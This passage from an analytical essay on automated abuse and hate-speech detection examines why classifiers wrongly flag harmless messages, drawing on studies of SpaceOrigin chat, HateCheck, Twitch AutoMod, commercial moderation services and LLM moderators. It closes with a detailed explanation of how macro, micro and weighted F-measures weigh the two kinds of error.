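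A comparison with the 2025 results supports the second possibility. The researchers again used 29 text measures, but with almost three times as many harmless messages as abusive ones. If the error rates had stayed the same, wrong flags would have risen from 58% to 80% of the mistakes. Instead they fell to about 35%, or 44% if the scores are for the abusive class alone. The classifier flagged only about 8% of the harmless messages, but it missed far more abuse. Training on mostly harmless messages probably made it less likely to flag messages.

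The formula for the error share still holds in this case. But it can predict the effect of a change in class sizes only if the error rates stay the same, and they usually change when researchers retrain a classifier on the new mixture.

### Evidence from other datasets

*Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (De Smedt, De Pauw and Van Ostaeyen, 2018) reports the full outcome counts for a classifier trained and tested on 45,000 jihadist tweets and 45,000 harmless ones. The classifier represented each tweet by its three-character sequences so that it could match variant spellings such as "kuffar" and "kufr". The researchers split the data into thirds and ran three tests, each time training on two thirds and testing on the rest.

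| Test | Wrong flags | Misses | Wrong flags as share of errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 2,887 | 2,425 | 54% |
| Second | 2,832 | 2,427 | 54% |
| Third | 2,989 | 2,400 | 55% |

Overall, the classifier wrongly flagged 19.4% of the harmless tweets and missed 16.1% of the jihadist ones. The classes were equal in size, so the higher error rate on harmless tweets must explain why wrong flags outnumbered misses. One plausible reason for the higher rate is that many of the harmless tweets came from journalists, imams and others who wrote about Islam, Iraq and Syria, and so used some of the same vocabulary as the jihadist tweets. The researchers had deliberately chosen such accounts, then added 15,000 random tweets on any topic.

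The published averages do not show this imbalance between the two kinds of mistake. De Smedt and colleagues report a precision of 82.30% and a recall of 82.26%, averaged over both classes. For jihadist tweets alone, precision was 81.3% and recall was 83.9%.

A further test used 50 jihadist manifestos and 450 Wikipedia articles. The classifier flagged 40 of the manifestos and 60 of the articles. It was more likely to misjudge a manifesto (20%) than an article (13%), the reverse of the result on tweets. Yet 60 of its 70 mistakes (86%) were wrongly flagged articles, because there were nine times as many articles as manifestos.

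De Smedt and colleagues warn that a real platform probably has thousands of harmless tweets for every hateful one. If there were 1,000 harmless tweets for each jihadist one, and the classifier kept its error rates from the balanced tests, it would wrongly flag about 1,200 harmless tweets for each jihadist tweet it missed. The share of its errors that fall on harmless tweets would rise from 55% to 99.9% without any change in how it treats a given tweet.

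Imbalanced data does not always produce this result. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets twice, once with each tweet on its own and once with the tweets that preceded it. The workers judged 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive without the preceding tweets and 800 (10%) with them. The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier on each set of labels, and gave those trained on the second set the preceding tweets as input too. Each run used 80% of the tweets for training and 10% for testing, and the researchers averaged the results of three runs.

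The table gives precision and recall for the abusive class. The rows for tweets with context are for one preceding tweet.

| Labels and input | Classifier | Precision | Recall | More common mistake |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Tweet alone | BERT | 79.1 | 86.5 | Wrong flags |
| Tweet alone | BiLSTM | 79.6 | 77.5 | Misses |
| Tweet alone | SVM | 83.6 | 72.1 | Misses |
| With context | BERT | 64.3 | 51.7 | Misses |
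| With context | BiLSTM | 49.4 | 40.4 | Misses |
| With context | SVM | 43.6 | 26.5 | Misses |

On single tweets, a little over 60% of BERT's mistakes were wrong flags, similar to the figure from SpaceOrigin. BERT flagged 4.8% of the non-abusive tweets and missed 13.5% of the abusive ones, so it was almost three times as likely to misjudge an abusive tweet as a non-abusive one. Wrong flags were still the majority because there were more than four times as many non-abusive tweets.

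The other two classifiers, given the same tweets and labels, made more misses than false alarms. So did BERT when Menini and colleagues trained it on fewer tweets, only 633 of them abusive. Its precision rose to 85.9% and its recall fell to 82.2%. Whether most mistakes fell on harmless tweets therefore depended on the type of classifier and its training data.

The tweets labelled with context are the clearest case in which misses outnumbered wrong flags even though most messages were harmless. Nine in ten were non-abusive, so equal error rates on abusive and non-abusive tweets would have made 90% of the mistakes wrong flags. But on the full set of tweets, every classifier made more misses than wrong flags, whether it received one, two, three or all of the preceding tweets. With one preceding tweet, BERT flagged only about 80 tweets in total for every 100 that were abusive, and more than 60%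 of its mistakes were misses. Wrong flags outnumbered misses in only one case, when the researchers left out some of the non-abusive tweets and gave BERT two preceding tweets. The difference was slight, with precision at 59.0% and recall at 62.9%.

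## Which harmless messages are mistaken for abuse

Cécillon and colleagues state in a single sentence that ambiguity plays a role in wrong flags. They do not count the ambiguous messages among those flags or compare the wrongly flagged messages with the harmless ones that their classifiers did not flag. The idea is plausible, and other researchers have tested parts of it on other data, but "ambiguous" covers at least three different problems.

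Some harmless messages share surface features with abuse, such as swear words or capital letters, but any attentive reader can tell that these look-alikes are harmless. Other messages depend on context, and nobody can judge them without information missing from the text, such as what the other person had just written. Still others are disputed because careful readers with the same information disagree about them. A classifier that understood language better would get the look-alikes right, but it would need more information to judge messages that depend on context, and disputed messages may have no correct answer.

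### From friendly swearing to plain insults

Friends often swear at each other. In a Twitter exchange quoted by Menini and colleagues, one user jokes about making an angry phone call and another replies, "I'm fucking hanging up now." The reply looks like the end of an argument when read alone, but the earlier tweet makes it obvious that it is part of the joke.

People also repeat abuse to report it. A player who writes "He called me a stupid bitch, can a moderator look at this?" repeats the insult they are complaining about. Counter-speech, or replies that challenge hateful remarks, raises the same difficulty. For example, "It's disgusting to call immigrants vermin" contains most of the hateful statement its writer rejects. Human readers can usually tell from the text of such messages that the writer is quoting or objecting.

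Reclaimed terms are slurs that members of the targeted group use about themselves, as in "queer and proud". The wording sometimes makes the meaning clear, but often the meaning depends on whether the author belongs to the group, which a short message rarely reveals.

Classifiers can also mistake dialect for abuse. In African American English, "that beat go hard as hell" is praise for a piece of music. A classifier's training data may include few such sentences, or the labels may come mainly from people who misread them. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sap and colleagues, who found that surface markers of African American English were more strongly correlated with hate speech than those of white-aligned English.

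A classifier can wrongly flag a message just because it names a group. "My grandmother was Jewish" insults nobody, but the word "Jewish" also appears often in hate speech.

The meaning of a plain insult is clear, but whether it counts as abuse depends on the rules. "You're an idiot" attacks a person, but not anyone's race, religion or other protected characteristic, so a detector of personal attacks should flag it and a detector of hate speech should not.

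### How a word becomes a sign of abuse

Suppose a swear word appeared in 60% of the abusive messages in the SpaceOrigin sample (393 of 655) and 5% of the harmless ones (about 95 of 1,890). About 81% of the messages with the word would then be abusive, so an algorithm that looked only at this word would learn to flag every message that contained it. Its overall false positive rate would be only 5%, but it would wrongly flag every harmless message that contained the word.

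Real classifiers weigh many features together, so the rest of a message can outweigh one word. Still, a few features can account for most of a classifier's performance. Cécillon and colleagues report that three of the 29 hand-chosen text measures for SpaceOrigin messages were enough to reach 97% of the full set's performance. These were the share of capital letters, a score for words that are typical of the abusive class, and the output of a simple classifier that looks at which words a message contains, none of which measures who is talking to whom or why.

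Labeling messages without their context can strengthen the link between swearing and abuse in training data. Menini and colleagues had workers label the same tweets with and without the preceding conversation, then measured how strongly the abusive label was associated with the presence of a word from a list of profanities. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the two always occur together), the association was 0.77 when workers saw each tweet alone and 0.39 when they saw the conversation. A classifier trained on the labels for isolated tweets would therefore learn to treat swearing as much stronger evidence of abuse than it was for workers who read the conversation.

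Classifiers can learn to associate the names of groups with hate. People who write hate speech often name their targets, so a minority's name may appear more often in a dataset's hateful messages than in its harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to the scores of commercial moderation services and found that the services frequently relied on group terms such as "black".

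### Tests built from look-alikes

*HateCheck* (2020) is a set of tests for hate speech detectors. Each test covers a single ability, such as recognising a threat or leaving counter-speech alone, because one overall score on ordinary test data can hide a specific weakness. Of the 3,728 short cases, 1,165 are not hateful. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the method to ten more languages, describes the harmless contrast cases as sharing vocabulary with hate while being "unambiguously non-hateful". It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

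The people who checked *HateCheck*'s labels agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Missing context or a dispute about the right answer is therefore unlikely to explain a wrong flag on these cases. The classifiers in the original tests correctly labelled 98–100% of the harmless profanity cases, so they had not simply learned to equate swearing with hate. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, the tests found that Perspective API, a widely used scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, had serious trouble with counter-speech, negated hateful statements and reclaimed slurs.

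Some language models have the same trouble. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, a bachelor's thesis by Dragomir (2026), tested two small open models, LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on an extended version of the test cases. Each prompt included one of seven definitions of hate speech. Some were short and general, while others followed the policies of Meta and Reddit or an article of the Croatian criminal code. The correct labels stayed the same for every definition.

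The table shows the percentage of harmless cases that LLaMA correctly left alone under four of the definitions.

| Harmless case | Basic | Meta-inspired | Reddit-inspired | Croatian law |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 3 | 16 | 34 | 11 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 13 | 27 | 33 | 19 |
| Negated hateful statements | 56 | 64 | 69 | 49 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 38 | 52 | 65 | 40 |
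| Insults to individuals | 45 | 23 | 35 | 15 |

Under the basic definition, LLaMA flagged 97% of the counter-speech that quoted hate. Definitions with more guidance on context helped, but even the best result was poor. The Croatian definition should have made personal insults easy to exclude, because it covers only public incitement to violence or hatred against protected groups. But LLaMA flagged 85% of personal insults under it, more than under any other definition, which suggests that it did not apply the definition closely.

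Across all the harmless cases, LLaMA's false positive rate was between 32% and 47%, depending on the definition, and Qwen's was between 21% and 32%. Under the basic definition, LLaMA made 501 wrong flags and 84 misses, so 86% of its mistakes were on harmless cases, which made up only 31% of the test. If harmless and abusive messages had been equally hard to classify, most mistakes would have been misses, so in this case the difficulty of the harmless messages does explain why wrong flags predominated.

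However, the result depended on the model and the definition. With the Croatian definition, Qwen wrongly flagged 249 cases and missed 469. These rates also don't predict how often either model would wrongly flag messages on a platform, because researchers constructed the test cases to probe particular weaknesses, and few players in a game chat quote hate speech to condemn it.

### An audit of Twitch's AutoMod

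Twitch is a live-streaming site where viewers comment in a chat beside the video. Its AutoMod tool uses machine learning to hold back unwanted comments, and each streamer can set how strict it is. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AutoMod from December 2024 and January 2025, mostly at the strictest setting. The researchers set up private streams to avoid exposing the public to hateful messages. They then used automated accounts to post comments from four research datasets and recorded which ones appeared in the chat.

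| Dataset | Contents | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SBIC | Real online comments | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Messages written to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written implicit hate and harmless text | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real implicit hate and harmless text | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod blocked hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, so knowing that it had blocked a message did not help predict whether the message was hateful. Shukla and colleagues used a language model to look for swear words in the harmless messages that AutoMod had blocked, and found profanity in nearly 73% of them. They take this as a sign that AutoMod relies heavily on swearing. To support that conclusion, we would also need to know the share of all harmless DynaHate messages that contain profanity,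 because if that share were also about 73%, AutoMod would have blocked harmless messages at the same rate with or without swearing.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that AutoMod relies on particular words. The researchers took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had let through, none of which contained a slur, and changed only the names of the groups, replacing them with slurs for the same groups. AutoMod then blocked all 110 messages.

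To test how Twitch's AutoMod treats harmless messages, researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write sentences that used them inoffensively, for example to educate or empower people. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow otherwise forbidden words in an empowering or affectionate sense when the intent is clear. Because the phrases came from a hand-picked list, the result applies to this kind of sentence and doesn't show how often AutoMod blocks harmless chat in general.

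### Commercial services and language models as moderators

Many sites use a paid or free outside service to score their users' comments. Hartmann and colleagues tested five such services between March and August 2024. Each cell of the table gives the false positive rate followed by the miss rate, in percent.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
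| Google Natural Language | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective API | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

(OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen doesn't fit its published accuracy of 70.3%, which would require a miss rate of about 54%. One of the two figures must be wrong.)

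Results differ a great deal between services, and also between datasets for a single service. Perspective wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, a collection of short posts in which the hate is mostly explicit, but only 1% of the harmless statements in ToxiGen, where it missed three quarters of the hate. A service's false positive rate therefore means little without a description of the harmless messages used to measure it.

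These errors have other causes besides difficult messages. Some of the services ranked hateful text above harmless text much more reliably than you would expect from their accuracy, and Hartmann and colleagues think poorly chosen thresholds may be partly responsible.

Mentions of groups produced some of the worst results. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of the statements were toxic, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Its errors on statements about disabled people were similarly skewed toward false positives.

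Jigsaw has since begun to retire Perspective, and platforms are turning to large language models, which can apply a policy written in ordinary language to each message. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how well such systems handle reclaimed slurs. They used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs aimed at Black people, gay men or women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and by majority vote about 59% of the uses were reclaimed.

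Four of the systems were general language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four were designed for moderation. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Across all 300 posts, the systems' agreement with the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A program that called every use reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt.

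The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems, because the annotators had to assume that each author belonged to the group in question, while WildGuard received only the post. WildGuard was also designed mainly to screen conversations between people and chatbots, not social media posts. But a platform that used it for social media would have the same problem, because platforms seldom know which groups their users belong to.

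Telling a model about reclaimed language did not always help. Definitions improved the results of some models but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. Chance and Chang gave Google's ShieldGemma a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy, and the F-measure for reclaimed uses rose from 45 to 64. The statement worked partly like a higher threshold, because it lowered the model's estimated probability of a violation for derogatory uses as well, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones.

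All the language models in these tests are well behind the best available in late 2026. The results are evidence about systems platforms could have been using, many of them small and cheap to run, but they don't show how the strongest current models would do.

### When careful readers disagree

The posts about reclaimed slurs came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of how Black, LGBTQIA+ and women social media users judge slurs aimed at their own groups. Without clear signs of the author's identity and intent, even members of the same group could disagree about a post, so recruiting annotators from the targeted group may not be enough to get reliable labels. The users' judgments also matched Perspective's scores poorly.

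Training doesn't remove disagreement either. Cercas Curry and colleagues recruited eight gender studies students to label messages to chatbots, and refined the instructions over three rounds of practice. Agreement on whether a message was abusive reached 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The students disagreed, for example, about whether "wtf" was abuse or just frustration, and they had to guess at the tone of messages such as "I KNOW!!!!". Only 20% of the labels were "abusive", but 27% of the messages got that label from at least one student. The two figures would have been nearly the same if everyone had agreed.

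Messages that annotators disagree about can add to both false positives and false negatives, because researchers usually reduce several labels to one by majority vote. If two of three annotators call a message harmless and the classifier flags it, it counts as a false positive, even though one annotator also considered it abusive. If two call it abusive and the classifier doesn't flag it, it counts as a false negative. Researchers can't measure this effect with the SpaceOrigin labels, because no moderator ruled on most of the harmless messages.

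### What the rest of the conversation adds

Human readers use context. In the experiment by Menini and colleagues, workers judged fewer tweets abusive when they could see the earlier tweets in the conversation. The number fell by 42% for tweets with one preceding tweet, 47% for those with two to five, and 56% for those with six or more. Longer threads contained less apparent abuse to begin with, but the percentage reduction was still larger for them.

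Context can also make a message look worse. Pavlopoulos and colleagues, whose work Menini and colleagues discuss, found that comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages seemed more toxic to readers who saw the context. They compared only 250 comments, and the context was just the parent comment and the discussion title. Still, readers may recognize a polite sentence as sarcastic only after reading the comment it answers.

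Getting a classifier to use the same information is harder. Cercas Curry and colleagues first trained three kinds of classifier on the user's message alone, then added the chatbot's preceding message, and then one more turn from each side.

| Classifier | Message alone | One preceding turn | Three preceding turns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SVM (support vector machine) | 84.35 | 82.71 | 74.46 |
| MLP (simple neural network) | 83.84 | 80.09 | 73.99 |
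| BERT | 88.92 | 88.96 | 88.18 |

The figures are macro F-measures. Adding context made no real difference to BERT's score but considerably lowered the scores of the other two classifiers. The researchers joined the turns into one text, and the two weaker classifiers used only word counts, so they could count a rude word from an earlier turn as part of the message being judged. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest another reason, that longer inputs made the data sparser.

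AutoMod doesn't seem to consider the surrounding conversation when it judges a message. Shukla and colleagues sent it 100 hateful messages, and it blocked 35. It blocked the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless messages, and changing the order of the messages made no difference. The messages were unrelated, however, so the test doesn't show whether AutoMod would ignore context in a real dialogue.

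Joining the comments in a conversation into a single string of text loses information about which comment answers which. *Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet and Clavel, 2025) keeps this information by representing each comment as a point in a graph and each reply as a link. Its graph neural network had significantly higher F-measures than classifiers given no context and classifiers given the preceding comments as one sequence. This suggests that some earlier attempts to use context failed because they represented the conversation badly, not because the conversation contained nothing useful. But the higher F-measures alone don't show whether the model flagged fewer harmless messages or caught more abuse.

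The SpaceOrigin results suggest, on every reading of the published scores, that most of the benefit of using the conversation came from catching hidden abuse. If the scores are averages over the two classes, adding the hand-chosen graph measures to the best text classifier at least halved its misses but increased its wrong flags. If the scores describe only the abusive class, misses fell from 135 to 79 or 66, depending on which of the two published pairs of scores is right, while wrong flags fell from 109 to 92 or did not change.

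Harmless messages may be mistaken for abuse partly because their conversations can have the same structure as abusive ones. A joke or a piece of news can draw a burst of replies to its author, as an insult can. Structure is also of little use for classifying a message that nobody reacts to.

Other context lies outside the conversation, such as whether two players have been friends for years or one has been harassing the other for weeks. Cécillon and colleagues tried to capture some of this history by giving players identifiers that stayed the same across conversations. A classifier could use these to recognise players who often talk to each other, but also to recognise known offenders and then flag their harmless messages.

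### Abuse that looks harmless

Ambiguity causes misses as well as wrong flags. One statement in ToxiGen links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. It contains no slur and names no group, so a classifier that depends on such words has nothing to detect. Shukla and colleagues found no profanity in 89.8% of the hateful messages that AutoMod let through. AutoMod's precision was also higher than its recall on all four datasets, so it made more misses than wrong flags. Its reliance on explicit words can explain both the harmless messages it blocked and the much larger number of hateful messages it allowed.

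HateDay's random sample of tweets also produced both offensive tweets that classifiers mistook for hate and ambiguous hateful tweets that they missed.

The four messages that Cécillon and colleagues discuss when comparing text and graph classifiers are all abusive, so the comparison gives no example of a harmless message mistaken for abuse. The text classifier caught "AUCUN RESPECT WTF?" ("NO RESPECT WTF"), perhaps because of the capital letters. It missed a message that had a disdainful tone but no rude words, which the graph classifier caught because a quarrel was developing around it.

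To test their explanation, several moderators would need to reread the wrong flags, the misses and a sample of messages the classifier got right, without knowing what it had decided. They should judge each message first alone and then with its conversation. Look-alikes would be clear from the text, messages that depend on context would become clear only with the conversation, and disputed ones would still divide the moderators. If ambiguity were as common among the misses as among the wrong flags, it would help explain why the classifier makes mistakes, but not why about 60% of them involve harmless messages.

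## What the macro F-measure computes and what it hides

Cécillon and colleagues ranked their 2025 classifiers by macro F-measure, the unweighted average of the F-measures for the abusive and non-abusive classes. They chose it because it counts both classes equally even in unbalanced data. A program that never flags anything scores badly on this measure, though it can score well on accuracy when abuse is rare. But the average doesn't show how many of a classifier's mistakes were false positives and how many were missed abuse. Researchers also calculate it in two different ways.

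### From the outcome table to the score

The counts estimated earlier for CamemBERT-M, on the assumption that its published precision and recall are averages over both classes, give this outcome table:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Abusive** | 497 | 158 | 655 |
| **Non-abusive** | 226 | 1,664 | 1,890 |
| **Total** | 723 | 1,822 | 2,545 |

The abusive class has a precision of 68.7% and a recall of 75.9%, which give an F-measure of 72.1. The non-abusive class has a precision of 91.3% and a recall of 88.0%, which give an F-measure of 89.7. The macro F-measure is the average of the two F-measures, 80.9.

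Both class scores reflect the same 384 mistakes, since every message that goes to the wrong class is also missing from the right one. This is easier to see if we write the F-measure as one minus a fraction. The top of the fraction is the number of mistakes, and the bottom is the number of messages in the class plus the number that received its label:

F(abusive) = 1 − 384 / (655 + 723) = 1 − 384 / 1,378 = 0.721

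F(non-abusive) = 1 − 384 / (1,890 + 1,822) = 1 − 384 / 3,712 = 0.897

The mistakes take 28 points off the score for the abusive class but only 10 off the score for the non-abusive class, because the abusive class is smaller.

A program that never flagged anything would have an F-measure of 0 for the abusive class and 85.2 for the non-abusive class, so its macro F-measure would be 42.6. CamemBERT-M scores 38 points higher than this program on macro F-measure, but only 11 points higher on accuracy.

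With two classes, guessing gives an expected macro F-measure of at most 50, according to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024). A classifier reaches that score by flagging messages at random at the same rate as abuse occurs. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from about 50 to 100, and a score of 60 is only 10 points better than guessing.

The macro F-measure gives the two classes equal weight, but they do not have equal influence on the score. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, argue that a macro average can favour rare labels, because even a guess scores high on a common label, while scores on a rare one can range from almost zero to one. The SpaceOrigin sample fits this description, since 36 of the 38 points that separate CamemBERT-M from the program that never flags come from the abusive class.

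If abuse is very rare, the F-measure for the non-abusive class is close to 100 for any classifier that flags few messages. The macro F-measure is then about halfway between 100 and the F-measure for the abusive class. A macro score of 80.9 would mean about 62 for the abusive class, and a macro score of 60 would mean about 20.

### Other measures with similar names

The same table gives several other measures. The micro F-measure pools the counts of both classes and, as shown earlier, equals accuracy when each message has one label. The weighted F-measure is the average of the class scores, weighted by class size. Many studies report only the F-measure for the abusive class. Balanced accuracy, also called macro recall, is the average of the two classes' recalls.

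| Measure | CamemBERT-M | Flags nothing | Flags everything |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy (micro F-measure) | 84.9 | 74.3 | 25.7 |
| Weighted F-measure | 85.1 | 63.3 | 10.5 |
| Macro F-measure | 80.9 | 42.6 | 20.5 |
| F-measure, abusive class only | 72.1 | 0.0 | 40.9 |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The weighted F-measure is a poor remedy for class imbalance because it weights each class by its size. In the SpaceOrigin sample, the non-abusive class gets 74% of the weight. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports the weighted F-measure alongside the macro version and describes the weighted one as a way to stop the majority class from dominating. Opitz sees no clear reason to prefer the weighted F-measure to accuracy. Adding a misclassified message to a test set can even raise the weighted F-measure, which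 cannot happen with accuracy.

The F-measure for the abusive class has the opposite weakness. Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier that can't tell the messages apart at all gets its best expected F-measure by flagging every one. In the SpaceOrigin sample, flagging everything scores 40.9, while a coin toss scores about 34. The F-measure also depends on which class researchers call positive. Swapping the two labels would change CamemBERT-M's result from 72.1 to 89.7. The macro F-measure stays the same after such a swap, and it is low for a classifier that flags everything.

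These differences make published results hard to compare. Mishra and colleagues list several results for the tweets that Waseem and Hovy collected. One system has a weighted F-measure of 93%, and another has F-measures of 75% for racism and 83% for sexism. The two systems could be closer than these scores suggest, because racist and sexist tweets together make up only about 32% of the data. If the second system had an F-measure of 95% on the harmless tweets, its weighted score would be about 90%. The 93% may also be too high, because the researchers tuned part of that system on data that included the test set.

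### Micro and macro scores on balanced data

The micro and macro F-measures can differ even on balanced data, although Cécillon and colleagues treated them as equivalent there in 2021. If the two classes are the same size, a program that never flags anything has a micro F-measure of 50. Its macro F-measure is only 33.3, the mean of its scores of 0 on the abusive class and 66.7 on the non-abusive class.

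For two classes of equal size, the relationship is:

macro F-measure = 1 − *e* / (1 − *d*²)

Here *e* is the share of messages that the classifier gets wrong, and *d* is the number of wrong flags minus the number of misses, divided by the number of messages. The micro F-measure is 1 − *e*. The macro score therefore equals the micro score only if wrong flags and misses are equally common, and is otherwise lower.

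The gap is usually tiny because *d* is squared. For the text classifier in the group's 2019 balanced test, the micro F-measure comes to 80.46 and the macro F-measure to 80.44. The claim that the two are equivalent was therefore mathematically wrong, but it probably made little difference to the published results.

The micro and macro F-measures can rank two classifiers differently when one classifier's mistakes are nearly all of one kind. Suppose there are 500 messages in each class. One classifier makes 100 wrong flags and 100 misses, so its micro and macro F-measures are both 80.0. Another makes no wrong flags and 195 misses. Its micro F-measure is higher, at 80.5, but its macro F-measure is lower, at 79.7.

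### Two formulas for the same name

There are two common ways to calculate a macro F-measure, as Opitz and Burst (2019) explain in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*. The first is the one used so far, which calculates an F-measure for each class and averages them. The second averages the precision of the classes, averages their recall, and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages:

first formula = [F(abusive) + F(non-abusive)] / 2

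second formula = 2 × average precision × average recall / (average precision + average recall)

Opitz and Burst prove that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first. The two agree only if precision equals recall within every class. With two classes, this means that the classifier flags as many harmless messages as it misses abusive ones. The two scores can differ by an amount arbitrarily close to 0.5, or 50 points on the scale used here.

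One of their examples, adapted here to abuse detection, shows how this happens. A classifier flags all 100 abusive messages in a batch, but also 10,000 of the 10,100 harmless ones, so it is wrong on about 98% of the messages. Precision is about 1% for the abusive class and 100% for the non-abusive class, while recall is 100% for the abusive class and about 1% for the non-abusive class. Average precision and average recall are both just over 50%, so the second formula, which takes their harmonic mean, gives 50.5. The first formula averages the F-measures of the two classes and gives 2.0, because either precision or recall is close to zero in each class.

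In practice, the differences are usually much smaller, but they can change which classifier ranks first. Opitz and Burst also tested random guessing on 1,000 artificial datasets in which one class made up about 95% of the data. The highest score was about 0.56 under the second formula and 0.41 under the first, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.72. They recommend the first formula because the second can give misleadingly high scores to classifiers that make mostly one kind of mistake. They want researchers to at least state which formula they used.

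Opitz examined 42 overview papers from classification contests at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions. The macro F-measure was the most common measure, but fewer than a quarter of the papers gave a formula for the measure they used. One team in a 2023 contest reported that it had developed its system without knowing that the organisers used the second formula.

The SpaceOrigin study has a similar problem. Cécillon and colleagues describe the first formula in their 2025 paper, but each F-measure they report is the harmonic mean of the precision and recall printed beside it, as the second formula would give.

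This could not happen under the first formula if the printed precision and recall are averages over both classes. The formulas agree only when precision equals recall within each class, which would make the averages equal too, but the printed precision and recall differ for every text method. Either the researchers used the second formula, or the scores describe the abusive class alone.

If they used the second formula, the effect was small. Based on the estimated counts, the first formula would lower the text baseline from 75.21 to 74.8 and the graph baseline from 83.40 to 82.8. CamemBERT-M would score 80.9 and CamemBERT-W 80.8, reversing their published order. The two conflicting pairs of precision and recall for the best combination of text and graphs would give F-measures of 87.0 and 86.4 instead of the same value.

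### What one more mistake costs

The macro F-measure puts an implicit price on each kind of mistake. To find it, let A be the number of abusive messages plus the number of flagged ones, and B the number of non-abusive messages plus the number left unflagged. For CamemBERT-M, A is 1,378 and B is 3,712. With *E* for the total number of mistakes, the first formula becomes:

macro F-measure = 1 − ½ × (*E* / A + *E* / B)

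Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one more harmless message. *E* rises by one, A rises by one because there is one more flag, and B falls by one. If it instead misses one more abusive message, *E* also rises by one, but A falls and B rises. When the numbers are large, the resulting losses are very close to:

cost of a wrong flag = ½ × [F(abusive) / A + (2 − F(non-abusive)) / B]

cost of a miss = ½ × [(2 − F(abusive)) / A + F(non-abusive) / B]

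For CamemBERT-M, one more wrong flag lowers the macro F-measure by 0.041 points, and one more miss lowers it by 0.058 points, about 1.4 times as much. A miss has the larger effect, even though the F-measure formula counts both kinds of mistake equally, because when the number of abusive messages is fixed, each additional miss also removes a correct flag.

As abuse becomes rarer, B grows much larger than A and the terms divided by B become negligible. The ratio of the two costs then approaches:

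cost of a miss / cost of a wrong flag = (2 − F(abusive)) / F(abusive)

When the F-measure for the abusive class is 0.72, missing an abusive message lowers the score about 1.8 times as much as a wrong flag does. The ratio is 1.2 at an F-measure of 0.9 and nine at 0.2. It therefore depends on how good the classifier already is, even though the harm to the people involved is the same. Researchers who use this measure to improve a weak classifier can accept many extra wrong flags to catch one more abusive message, while those with a strong classifier can accept hardly more than one.

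The limit agrees with a more general result for the F-measure of a single class. In *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015) prove that finding the classifier with the best F-measure is equivalent to finding the one with the lowest weighted total of errors, if each miss has weight 2 − F and each wrong flag has weight F. Here F is the highest F-measure that any available classifier can reach. Anyone who chooses a classifier by its F-measure is therefore also choosing how heavily to weight misses relative to wrong flags, usually without knowing the ratio.

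Researchers can change the relative weight of misses and wrong flags by choosing a different version of the F-measure. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) also reports F0.5, which gives more weight to precision, and F2, which gives more weight to recall. It recommends F0.5 where wrong flags are harmful and F2 where missed hate speech puts users at risk. The proof by Puthiya Parambath and colleagues also covers these variants, with a weight of 1 + β² − F for a miss, where β is the number in the variant's name. For CamemBERT-M's abusive class, a miss counts about 0.8 times as much as a wrong flag under F0.5 and 5.7 times as much under F2.

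### Equal scores for different mistakes

CamemBERT-W and CamemBERT-M make different mistakes but have almost the same F-measure. On the estimated counts, CamemBERT-M makes 1.44 extra wrong flags for each extra abusive message it finds. A miss lowers the macro F-measure by almost exactly as much as 1.44 wrong flags do, so the extra wrong flags cancel out the gain.

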